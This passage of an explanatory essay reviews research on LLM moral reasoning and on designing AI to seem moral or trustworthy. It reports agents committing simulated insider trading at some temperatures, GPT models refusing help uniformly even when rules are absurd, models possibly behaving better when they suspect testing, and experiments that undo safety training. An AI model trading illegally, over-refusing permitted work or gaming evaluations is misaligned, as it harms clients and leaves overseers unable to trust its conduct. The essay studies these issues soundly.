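In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested both skills. Six LLMs and a group of ordinary people read short moral cases. They listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and identified what further information would help. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs without knowing who had written them.

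On 12 cases from earlier research, no LLM did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five skills, and GPT-4o did better on four. A second test used 12 unpublished cases that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. On these cases, three of the six LLMs did significantly worse than the humans at finding the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the weakest, and its estimated score implies that it would win about 41% of comparisons with the human answers.

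The irrelevant details may not explain all of this drop. The LLMs could have seen the published cases in training, but not the new ones. In both experiments, the researchers picked the best human answer to each case but used each LLM's first answer, which made the humans harder to beat. The judges were again members of the public, who may have responded to style. They rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than other people's, perhaps because philosophers are no better at this task or because the judges couldn't recognize better answers.

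*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested models without human judges. It put an unrelated story, such as one about a picnic or a foul smell, before each moral question and checked whether the model's choice changed. Unpleasant stories generally made models less likely to follow ordinary moral rules. On questions with a clearly better option, such as helping a hit-and-run victim instead of ignoring them, unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing that option by more than 30 percentage points on average. But three of the four models were very small, and many of the effects on the fourth, GPT-4.1, weren't significant.

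### Do the reasons match the choices?

A model might identify the right facts and still give reasons that have little to do with its choice. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 LLMs six classic dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Another LLM then classified more than 600 answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. These run from fear of punishment through following society's rules to universal ethical principles.

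The top two stages accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with about 20% for human adults. Even the smallest model's answers were mostly at these stages. For most models, the choices broadly matched the reasons. But a few, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, tended to combine high-stage reasons with choices that the researchers associated with lower stages.

Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", which goes further than their evidence. LLMs don't grow up, so there is no obvious reason to expect their answers to spread across the stages as human answers do. Kohlberg's stages also classify reasons, not actions, and a person at any stage could be for or against stealing the drug, so it's hard to say what a mismatch between the stage of a reason and the stage of a choice means. The study better supports a simpler point, that if nearly every LLM talks about dignity and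 universal rights, such talk can't help anyone tell a good model from a bad one.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked only at models' choices, not their reasons. A model that weighs moral wrongs against each other should be transitive, meaning that if it judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it also judges A worse than C. The researchers showed five LLMs pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongs and asked which was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty or care for people's physical well-being.

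The researchers formed 21 pairs from seven principles and presented each pair in both orders at six levels of severity. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model and 60 sets in total. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable choices fitted a single ranking. Only eight sets passed a stricter test that required a probability of at least 90% for every preferred choice. Swapping the order of the two sentences changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of them, Grok's ranking of physical harm moved from the worst wrong to second from last.

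The models' choices were still far more orderly than chance. If a coin toss decided each pair, all 21 choices would fit a ranking only about once in 416 sets (7!/2<sup>21</sup>). A single inconsistent pair can also make a set fail. So the models did seem to rank moral wrongs, but unstably. Their choices might have been more consistent if they had reasoned before answering, as many current models do, but the researchers had to run them without that reasoning.

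Averaging hid the instability. When Wasson and colleagues combined each model's 12 sets, four of the five models ranked the wrongs neatly, from physical harm as the worst to disloyalty as the least bad. Most people also rank those two this way. An evaluator who looked only at the averages would have concluded that these models had stable, human-like values.

### The same dilemma in different words

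Libert and colleagues tested how models behave as agents. In one simulation, an agent monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. In another, a support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned it down because of the cost. In the third, someone asks a financial company's agent about the company's data policies, but the agent has instructions to send a link instead of explaining them.

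Both options in each dilemma are defensible, so the researchers didn't score which one a model chose. They scored four properties of its choices:

- Stability (S): the choice stays the same when only the wording changes.
- Monotonicity (M): as the stakes rise, the choice shifts in one direction or not at all.
- Decisiveness (D): the model doesn't choose as if by tossing a coin.
- Pareto viability (P): when everyone involved wants the same option and the rules allow it, the model picks it.

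The overall score is (S × M × D × P)<sup>1/4</sup>, or zero if P is negative. A model that completely lacks one property therefore scores zero, however well it does on the others.

Average scores for the nine models ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. Rewording a dilemma changed how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points, and for eight of the nine models the change exceeded 50 points in at least one dilemma. A model's score on one dilemma was also a poor guide to its scores on the others. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the leak dilemma and 0.21 on the data policies dilemma.

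The models did respond to things that matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it cost almost nothing, but only 2% of the time when it cost half the customer's monthly pension.

The same model shows how a high score can hide a fault. It always explained the data policies, which earned it 0.81, the best score on that dilemma. But it kept explaining them even after the legal team reported errors in the documents and the customer asked to read the policy online instead. To someone watching a single conversation, this insistence on openness might look like integrity. Yet the model's Pareto score, which is twice the success rate minus one, was 0.43, meaning it chose the option that everyone wanted only about 72% of the time.

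Libert and colleagues suggest that LLM agents aren't currently the kind of thing that can be aligned. Three simulations are limited evidence for such a broad claim, especially since a change of wording is most likely to change a decision when both options are defensible. A model whose decision to send a link varies with the wording may still consistently refuse to help someone make a bomb.

### The case that frontier models reason well

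Seth Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that today's best systems are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". Lazar co-wrote *Discerning What Matters* but now considers its set of cases far too small. He invites sceptics to put any moral problem to a leading model and see how sensible the answer is. This test relies on impressions, but Lazar's research group also has better evidence.

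Lazar distinguishes analytical competence (recognising and understanding reasons) from practical competence (acting on them). His optimistic conclusions are about analytical competence. He thinks it could help with practical competence, because agents will face far too many situations for anyone to write a rule for each. But he calls this a bet, and notes that people who want to behave better don't usually start by getting a doctorate in moral philosophy.

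*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), one of the group's newer studies, repeats the test with irrelevant details on a much larger scale. The researchers had eight newer models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. They presented each case both alone and with distractions, such as irrelevant details, an unrelated chat, or one of the stories that Shaw and colleagues used. They then used a program that converts text into numbers to measure how similar the lists were in meaning.

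Lists for the same case had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. Even for the same case, lists from a tiny model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, were often no more similar than unrelated lists, so the test can detect failure. The distractions apparently had little effect on which facts the larger models noticed.

The researchers point out that a model could also pass by giving nearly the same generic list every time. The comparison with unrelated cases should expose the crudest versions of this, because a generic list would look similar there too. The result also doesn't contradict Shaw and colleagues, because they measured choices, and a model could list the same facts after reading about a foul smell and still choose differently.

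The other study, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), re-examines *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on which models had done rather poorly. Philosophers wrote the marking criteria for its 1,000 moral dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar marked 13 models against the public half of these criteria, and the average score was 70.9%. But no humans had taken the same test, so nobody knew whether that was a good score.

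Zhu and Lazar therefore had LLMs write criteria, as the philosophers had done. Criteria written by three frontier models covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included. In the 100 cases where the philosophers seemed to have added most, 11 models produced 2.26 times as many considerations that the philosophers had left out as the philosophers produced that the models had left out.

They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. Some combined several demands. After two LLMs rewrote these criteria to be more general, the average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

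These results show that the original scores understated the models' knowledge, but the revised test may be too easy. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0% on it, slightly ahead of the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The philosophers and the models also tended to add different kinds of considerations. Consequences, harms and benefits made up more than a third of those that only the philosophers included, but less than a sixth of those that only the models included. Many of the models' additions were about presentation, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of these may not count as moral considerations.

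Even with these reservations, ignorance is no longer a good explanation when a frontier model behaves badly in an ordinary situation, because the model could probably have listed the reasons against what it did.

The optimistic studies mostly measure what models can say about a case, while several of the pessimistic ones measure whether their choices stay consistent, so both could be right. Lazar himself describes a failure of practical competence. His group asked models to help people get around various rules, some reasonable and some unjust or absurd. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition, and a polite refusal can look conscientious even when the rule is absurd. Lazar blames this pattern of refusals on the models' training rather than a lack of ability.

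### From words to conduct

Snoswell and colleagues write that LLMs' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. In an appendix, Libert and colleagues report a test of behaviour in which an AI agent that trades shares had the chance to commit insider trading. Unlike their three dilemmas, this test had one option that was clearly wrong. The researchers ran each model 300 times at each of 11 temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words.

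| Model | Insider trading at its best temperature | Insider trading at its worst temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | About 0% | About 0% |
| GPT-5 | About 0% | About 0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | About 0% | About 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% | About 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% | 53.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 59% | 76% |

DeepSeek V3.1 was ten times as likely to break the law at one temperature as at another, so its good behaviour at one setting would be a poor reason to trust it at another. Rewording the scenario also shifted the rate of insider trading by up to 88.7 percentage points, which means wording can change a decision even when one option is plainly wrong. An agent that has traded illegally can still write its client a courteous report, though the researchers didn't measure how moral the agents seemed.

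These results come from one simulated scenario and from models released in 2025, so they can't show how often today's agents misbehave in real work.

Lazar praises Claude in particular for its open-ended moral reasoning, and suspects this is why people could trust it with such a wide range of work. Claude's clean record on insider trading fits that view. But GPT-OSS 120B's record was equally clean, even though Kasat and colleagues had found an unusually large gap between its reasons and its choices. How well a model discusses dilemmas may therefore be a poor predictor of whether it will break the law when it can.

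Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence if the model suspects that it is being tested.

### Is behaviour all anyone has to go on?

A sceptic might reply that nobody can see into another person's mind either. People judge their friends and doctors by how they behave, so perhaps a machine that behaves like an aligned one is aligned in the only sense anyone could check.

In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), Floridi and Sanders defend a view of this kind, with a definition of agency that does not require consciousness. They count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. They separate being the source of a harm from being responsible for it, so people could repair, disconnect or delete a harmful program without blaming it. They also propose setting a threshold on an agent's observable behaviour and calling the agent good if it always stays within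 the threshold and evil if it sometimes crosses it.

John Danaher's "Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle" (2020) defends "ethical behaviourism", the view that we should accept that a robot has moral status if it consistently behaves much like beings we already believe have it. Danaher allows that inner experience may be what matters, but argues that behaviour is our evidence for it, in other people as well as in robots.

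His argument is about how we should treat robots, not whether we can rely on them. If we wrongly grant a robot moral status, we may be needlessly kind to a machine that feels nothing, but somebody may get hurt if we wrongly judge it to be aligned. Caution is therefore a reason to accept weaker evidence for moral status but to demand stronger evidence for alignment.

In "Moral Zombies" (2021), Carissa Véliz argues that a moral agent must be able to feel, however well it behaves. She compares algorithms to imaginary beings that act just like moral people but have no experiences. To understand what it means to hurt someone, she argues, one has to know what pain feels like. An algorithm that feels nothing can have "values" only as weighted items on a list. It can't really value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons.

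If Véliz is right, an LLM without feelings could never be fully morally competent, because competence requires acting on moral considerations and not just producing the right output. But it could still be aligned. A moral zombie that never guessed a dose would be a safer adviser than a person with feelings who sometimes did. Véliz's argument also gives a tester no way to tell a safe zombie from a dangerous one, so the tester still has to look at behaviour.

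A behaviourist, though, needs to observe a lot of behaviour under many conditions. Floridi and Sanders's threshold applies to everything an agent does, and Danaher asks for consistency. The four scores that Libert and colleagues use depend only on behaviour, yet they reveal faults that no single conversation could.

To see roughly how much observation this takes, suppose an agent cheats in 4% of its tasks, and each task is independent of the others. Someone who watches ten tasks has a 66% chance of seeing no cheating (0.96<sup>10</sup>). To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they would have to watch 74 tasks and recognise cheating whenever it happened. Even then, they would know little about how the agent behaves on other kinds of task.

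Ratings of perceived moral agency are based on much less evidence. Participants in the studies described earlier typically read a few sentences about a system, watched a video or chatted with it for several minutes. A rating given after a six-minute chat reflects at most six minutes of behaviour, much of which is tone.

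## Should designers ever try to make an AI seem moral, and what else could they aim at?

A machine can also cause trouble if people can't tell what its values are. Nurses may refuse to work beside a robot if they don't know whether it will respect a patient's privacy, even if its makers built it carefully. Some researchers therefore want designers to make a machine's good conduct visible, and some want people to treat machines more as they treat one another.

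### Cooperation with machines

Kuipers argues in *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (2018) that society grows richer through cooperation, and that cooperation needs trust because anyone who cooperates is vulnerable to a partner who doesn't. Social norms, including moral ones, discourage people from exploiting that vulnerability. Robots that drive cars or look after elderly people will need the same trust, so they have to show that they follow these norms.

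Kuipers illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners, held apart, can each testify against the other. If neither testifies, each serves one year, and if both do, each serves three. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves four. A purely selfish prisoner always testifies, because doing so saves a year whatever the other does. Two selfish prisoners therefore serve three years each.

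Now suppose a prisoner stays silent, and the partner also stays silent with probability p. The expected sentence is 4 − 3p years, which is shorter than three years if p is above one third. A partner who seems to respect norms raises the prisoner's estimate of p. If the estimate is right, both can gain. But if the real p is 0.1, the expected sentence for staying silent is 3.7 years. A good impression can persuade people to cooperate, but whether they benefit depends on what the partner does.

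*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes a recurrent "machine penalty", in which people cooperate less with a partner identified as artificial. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, found less helpful behaviour and less moral engagement towards artificial partners than towards human ones, and urges designers to promote both.

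Seeming moral might reduce this penalty. *Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots*, by Frazier, McCurry and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people saw more agency in a robot that followed social norms than in one that broke them, and trusted it more. But perceived agency also correlated with trust regardless of how well the robot followed norms. If that link is causal, a designer could increase trust in a robot by making it seem to have more agency, even if its conduct stayed the same or got worse.

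Designers can encourage cooperation in other ways. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* cites experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced the bias against partners people assumed to be machines. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that when people saw only anonymous totals for their group, the group's behaviour, but not the partners' labels, predicted cooperation. The wider evidence on whether AI helps or harms cooperation is mixed.

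Kuipers's advice is about conduct. A self-driving car should earn trust by obeying traffic laws, signalling its intentions and giving way when appropriate. If a ball bounces into the road, the car should slow down in case a child follows. Kuipers doesn't think this requires a true moral agent that can take responsibility for what it does. The argument supports building machines that visibly follow norms, but it gives little reason to try to raise a score on Banks's scale.

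### Making good intentions visible

Conduct alone may not be enough. The robot that asked whose phone to break seemed willing to break one, though it never would have. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) argues that robots that miscommunicate their moral dispositions in this way needlessly damage their working relationships with people.

Grastien, Benn and Thiébaux (2021), in *Computing Plans that Signal Normative Compliance*, propose that a robot should act only in ways that are unambiguously permissible. In their example, a delivery robot may cross a certain area when empty but not while carrying a package. An observer receives messages from some of the places the robot passes, but they don't include times or directions. The most efficient permitted route goes out past a message point and returns, empty, through the restricted area. Making the same trip in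 reverse would break the rule but send the observer the same message.

Grastien and colleagues have the robot find the permitted plan that takes the least effort, then the least-effort forbidden plan that would look the same to the observer. The robot keeps the permitted plan only if the forbidden one would take more effort by a set margin, since a sensible rule-breaker wouldn't do extra work to break the rule. Otherwise, it looks for a plan that would produce different observations. This method can take an enormous amount of computation. It also assumes that rule-breakers want to save effort, so it offers little reassurance about a robot that aims to do harm regardless of effort.

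Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan (2026), in *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments*, observe that a robot's claim to mean no harm won't calm a suspicious person. They borrow from economics the idea of a costly signal, an action that a less trustworthy party would find hard to fake. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with valuables in one room. It can shut the door to that room so that it can't steal anything, which they call preemptive commitment, or it can turn away from the door early and take a longer route to its work, which they call legible avoidance.

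In their user study, people preferred legible avoidance on several measures, both to preemptive commitment and to taking the most efficient route. Perhaps they find a robot that shuts doors annoying. But in the researchers' model, preemptive commitment makes a violation impossible, while a robot that has turned away could still come back. A company that used people's preferences to choose between legible avoidance and preemptive commitment would therefore pick the weaker guarantee.

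The case for signalling is sound, but it only supports accurate signals. The phone robot should seem exactly as unwilling to break phones as it is. Moral language is also a poor signal for a chatbot, because a chatbot can produce it without effort or risk. Asking which drug the man's mother takes is a better signal, because it risks annoying a user who wants a quick answer. It also makes the advice safer, even if the user doesn't think better of the chatbot for asking.

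### Can people trust alignment they can't see?

If people can't tell a well-aligned chatbot from a bad one, they have no good reason to trust either. A defender of making AI seem moral can correctly point this out, but it matters how people tell the two apart.

Suppose half of all medical chatbots are safe, and 90% of both the safe and the unsafe ones speak of dignity and care. Such language is not evidence of safety, so someone who hears it should still think there is a 50% chance that the chatbot is safe. Suppose an outside laboratory then runs a test that 90% of safe chatbots and 10% of unsafe ones pass. A pass raises the chance that the chatbot is safe to 90%.

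In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Q. Vera Liao of Microsoft Research and S. Shyam Sundar (2022) ask how developers can communicate trustworthiness responsibly and how to protect users from deceptive attempts to win their trust. These questions are linked because dishonest developers can usually copy any sign of trustworthiness that is easy to display.

Designers could try to make the moral impression true by building a real moral agent. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) considers this as a route to value alignment and rejects it. Even if engineers could build such an agent, its values might not match ours, especially if it were autonomous. People who trusted it because it was a moral agent could still be wrong about what it would do.

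### Matching perception to fact

If perceived moral agency is hazardous because users' perceptions can be wrong, designers could instead aim for a closer match between those perceptions and what the system can do. For each task, developers would need to test what the system can do, ask users what they think it can do, and try to reduce the difference.

In this example with invented numbers, a chatbot correctly explains what a drug does 95% of the time, but gives a safe answer to questions about changing a dose only 40% of the time. Users estimate these rates at 70% and 65%. The brackets show how many percentage points each estimate is above or below the test result.

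| | Explaining a drug | Changing a dose | Average gap | Average size of gap, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | 95% | 40% | – | – |
| Users' estimates at first | 70% (−25) | 65% (+25) | 0 | 25 |
| After a warmer tone | 80% (−15) | 75% (+35) | +10 | 25 |
| After a general disclaimer | 60% (−35) | 55% (+15) | −10 | 25 |
| After the chatbot marks what it does badly | 85% (−10) | 45% (+5) | −2.5 | 7.5 |

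At first, users underrate the chatbot on one task and dangerously overrate it on the other. These errors average to zero, so a developer who looked only at the average gap would think users had judged the chatbot perfectly. A warmer tone raises both estimates and a disclaimer lowers both, so each makes one error smaller and the other larger. Only the last change reduces both errors, because it gives users a way to tell the tasks apart. The warmer tone and the disclaimer get the same score in the final column, even though the warmer tone leaves more people overrating the dose advice. A developer would want to count that error more heavily.

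This target also has weaknesses. A terrible chatbot that everyone knows is terrible has no gap between perception and fact, so measuring the gap can't replace ordinary tests of quality. Averages across users can also hide a split between people who trust the chatbot far too much and people who refuse to use it. And developers can only compare perception with fact where the fact is measurable. They can measure accuracy on drug doses, but tests of moral competence are still too immature to give a trustworthy figure for, say, advice about a family quarrel.

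### Emotional alignment

In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) similarly propose that an AI should be designed to draw out emotional reactions that fit its real capacities and moral status. An AI has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. If today's chatbots have no significant moral status, then under this policy developers shouldn't give them a manner that makes users grieve for them.

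People can overshoot by caring too much about an AI, or undershoot by caring too little. A parent who overshoots might pay for a companion chatbot's luxury features instead of a child's emergency dental care. Schwitzgebel and Sebo illustrate undershooting with an imagined future AI that has all the interests of an adult human but is housed in a bland box with a text-only interface. It yearns to live, but it can only display a notice that deleting the program will cancel its tasks, followed by "Continue? Y/N". People can also respond to the wrong feeling, for example if a company built a sentient assistant that longed for rest but designed it to express delight at working 168 hours a week.

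Their policy is mostly about moral patiency, but they give an example that bears on moral agency. It can be fitting to feel frustrated with a baby who spills juice on the rug, but not to resent the baby, who can't yet reason about right and wrong. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that can't answer for its actions shouldn't have a manner that invites people to blame it instead of the company behind it.

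The hardest problem is that experts disagree about the facts. Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that designs should convey this uncertainty in detail. If a system probably has agency but probably isn't sentient, its design should suggest agency but not feelings. That may be very difficult, because when Pauketat and colleagues described the assistant Corion only as autonomous, people also saw it as much more sentient.

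People's feelings about an AI can also conflict with their beliefs about it. Someone may believe a label saying "I am not sentient" and still be moved by the robot's expressive face. If designers know that people tend to overreact to a certain kind of chatbot, they can tone down its human features to compensate, which Schwitzgebel and Sebo compare to a sniper allowing for wind. They are more doubtful about deliberately creating a false impression to reduce harm, since that is arguably deception.

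Changing the AI to close the gap between what people believe about it and what it is would not always be right either. If players believe that the characters they punch in a video game are suffering, giving the characters the capacity to suffer would make the belief true, but it would be deeply wrong because the players would then cause real suffering.

### Trust based on evidence

In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) ask when users have good reason to trust an assistant. They look for competence and alignment in both the assistant and its developer. The assistant must be able to do its job and must serve the user's values and interests. The developer must have the skill to build such an assistant and the motives to do so.

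The account has to include the developer because a well-made product can serve someone other than the user. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who thinks of an assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit the user's tastes. In fact, the developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. The assistant is working as intended, so testing it against the developer's goals would reveal no fault.

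They want evidence at three levels:

- The design of the assistant, including safety research, evaluations before release and studies of how people interact with it.
- The practices of the organisation that builds it.
- Governance by outsiders, such as regulators who can check on the public's behalf.

People already trust professionals in roughly this way. The man with the dizzy mother needn't know anything about his pharmacist's character, because training, licences and the law give him grounds for confidence. Manzini and colleagues note that such assurances reduce the need for trust. A chatbot's caring manner instead encourages people to trust it without giving them any assurance.

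Of the four alternatives, this one aims most directly at alignment, but it is demanding for everyone involved. Few users will read an evaluation report, so most will have to trust whoever summarises it. The developer also knows far more than any outsider about what the product optimises for. Large models can behave in unexpected ways, and assistants will meet situations that nobody tested, so Manzini and colleagues describe the evidence as a signal of trustworthiness rather than full proof. A safety certificate could also become a new proxy, because companies will train for it if it sells products.

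Manzini and colleagues accept some humanlike behaviour. A friendly AI tutor might make a child more willing to practise calculus, and they see no harm in that if the friendliness doesn't mislead the child about what the tutor can do or whose interests it serves.

### Fewer humanlike cues

A simpler approach is to remove the cues that make people see a mind. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recommend avoiding any humanlike cue that implies more than the system needs for its job. A voice assistant's voice, for example, could be clear but audibly artificial. They also describe three suggestions by the philosopher Jonathan Birch for breaking the illusion. A chatbot could introduce itself with a short explanation of what it is, regularly invite users to adjust its personality as they would a character's in a role-playing game, or occasionally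 step out of character.

Removing cues may also make people less likely to blame the AI. Ladak and colleagues want designers to manage perceptions of AIs' moral agency so that people hold the right parties responsible.

The benefits are uncertain, however. Freire and colleagues warn that people may keep responding to a chatbot as if it were human even when they know it isn't. Technical knowledge doesn't reliably prevent this. They describe a study in which students felt closer to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and thought it more intelligent after a week of programming workshops about it. Advice with no moral language was also just as influential in the trolley experiments.

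Humanlike features can make a system easier and more comfortable to use, and Freire and colleagues doubt that removing them all is possible or even desirable. They favour keeping a friendly tone where it helps, being open about what the system is, and testing whether users can still judge it properly and stop using it when they want to.

Training a model to deny having a mind might also make it worse at understanding other minds. In humans, theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, includes thinking about one's own mental states. A chatbot without this ability would struggle to advise someone about a quarrel.

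In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) compared three small models from Meta and Google with versions in which they had undone the effect of safety training. The altered versions were much more likely to claim to have minds, but they did not do significantly better on any of three theory-of-mind tests. On one test they scored about four points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance. So there was no sign that discouraging claims to a mind had damaged the models' social reasoning.

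It did seem to have side effects. In a follow-up, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, the researchers asked models and 500 people to rate, from 0 to 10, how much mind various things have.

| What was rated | Normal models | Models without the effect of safety training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
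| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |

The normal models attributed about as much mind to chatbots as people did, but much less to animals. Their answers to survey questions about religion, values and hope were also less like the public's. A developer who wanted only to stop a chatbot from claiming feelings might therefore make it worse at discussing a dog's welfare.

Undoing safety training also makes a model comply with harmful requests, so this comparison changes far more than what the model says about itself. To narrow the comparison, Kim and colleagues pushed the models directly towards saying that they were conscious. This produced the same pattern, with larger shifts and again no effect on theory of mind. But the models were small, and test questions about who believes what are much simpler than advising a real family. The researchers also mention that early in their work, suppressing claims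 to consciousness did make every model they looked at worse at theory of mind, and that this changed as new models came out. Developers seem to have solved the problem for these models, but would need to check that it hasn't returned in others.

### What developers say they want

Leading developers disagree about how their products should appear to users. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, is the clearest supporter of fewer cues. In an August 2025 essay, he warned of "seemingly conscious AI", which would show the outward signs of consciousness so convincingly that people would campaign for its rights. He saw no evidence that current systems are conscious, and argued that companies should make AI as useful as possible while minimizing those signs.

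OpenAI's position is closer to a compromise. In a June 2025 essay on relationships between people and AI, Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behaviour, distinguished whether a model is conscious from how conscious it seems to users. Scientists may not settle the first question for a long time, but developers influence the second with every choice about a model's tone. Jang wanted ChatGPT to be warm and polite without implying an inner life. It could say it was doing well when asked, but it shouldn't have an invented past or a fear of death.

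Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets a more ambitious goal: for Claude to have good values and act on them with judgement. The company says it cares more about Claude's ethical practice than its skill at ethical theory. Anthropic treats Claude's moral status as an open question and does not want to train the model to confidently deny having any. Suleyman would regard that openness as a risk, while Schwitzgebel and Sebo's policy would favour expressing uncertainty where experts are uncertain.

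All three documents say that the company wants to avoid misleading people, but they differ on which impression would be misleading. Anthropic is aiming for real moral agency, or something close to it, rather than the appearance of it. It also acknowledges in its constitution that this could fail, and asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight because imperfect training might leave a model with bad values that neither the model nor the company had noticed. That precaution makes sense only if a model might sound sincerely good without being good. These are statements of intent, and whether any of the companies' models live up to them has to be tested.

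### What the law requires

Laws on humanlike AI deal mainly with whether people know they are talking to a machine. Freire and colleagues summarise several of them. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know from the start of an interaction that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context. California requires operators of companion chatbots to give a clear notice if a person could be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, with repeated notices for minors. New York requires operators of AI companions to notify users at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and every three hours during continued use.

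China has considered going further by regulating the relationship between users and AI. Draft rules from its internet regulator in December 2025 covered AI services that imitate human personalities and engage users emotionally. They would have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and made providers watch for signs of emotional dependence and step in.

A chatbot can meet all of these duties to notify and still sound more conscientious than it is. A medical chatbot could state at the start of every conversation that it is an AI, speak movingly about an old woman's dignity, and then guess the dose of her medicine. The notice might not protect her much either, since such labels didn't weaken the AI's influence in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.
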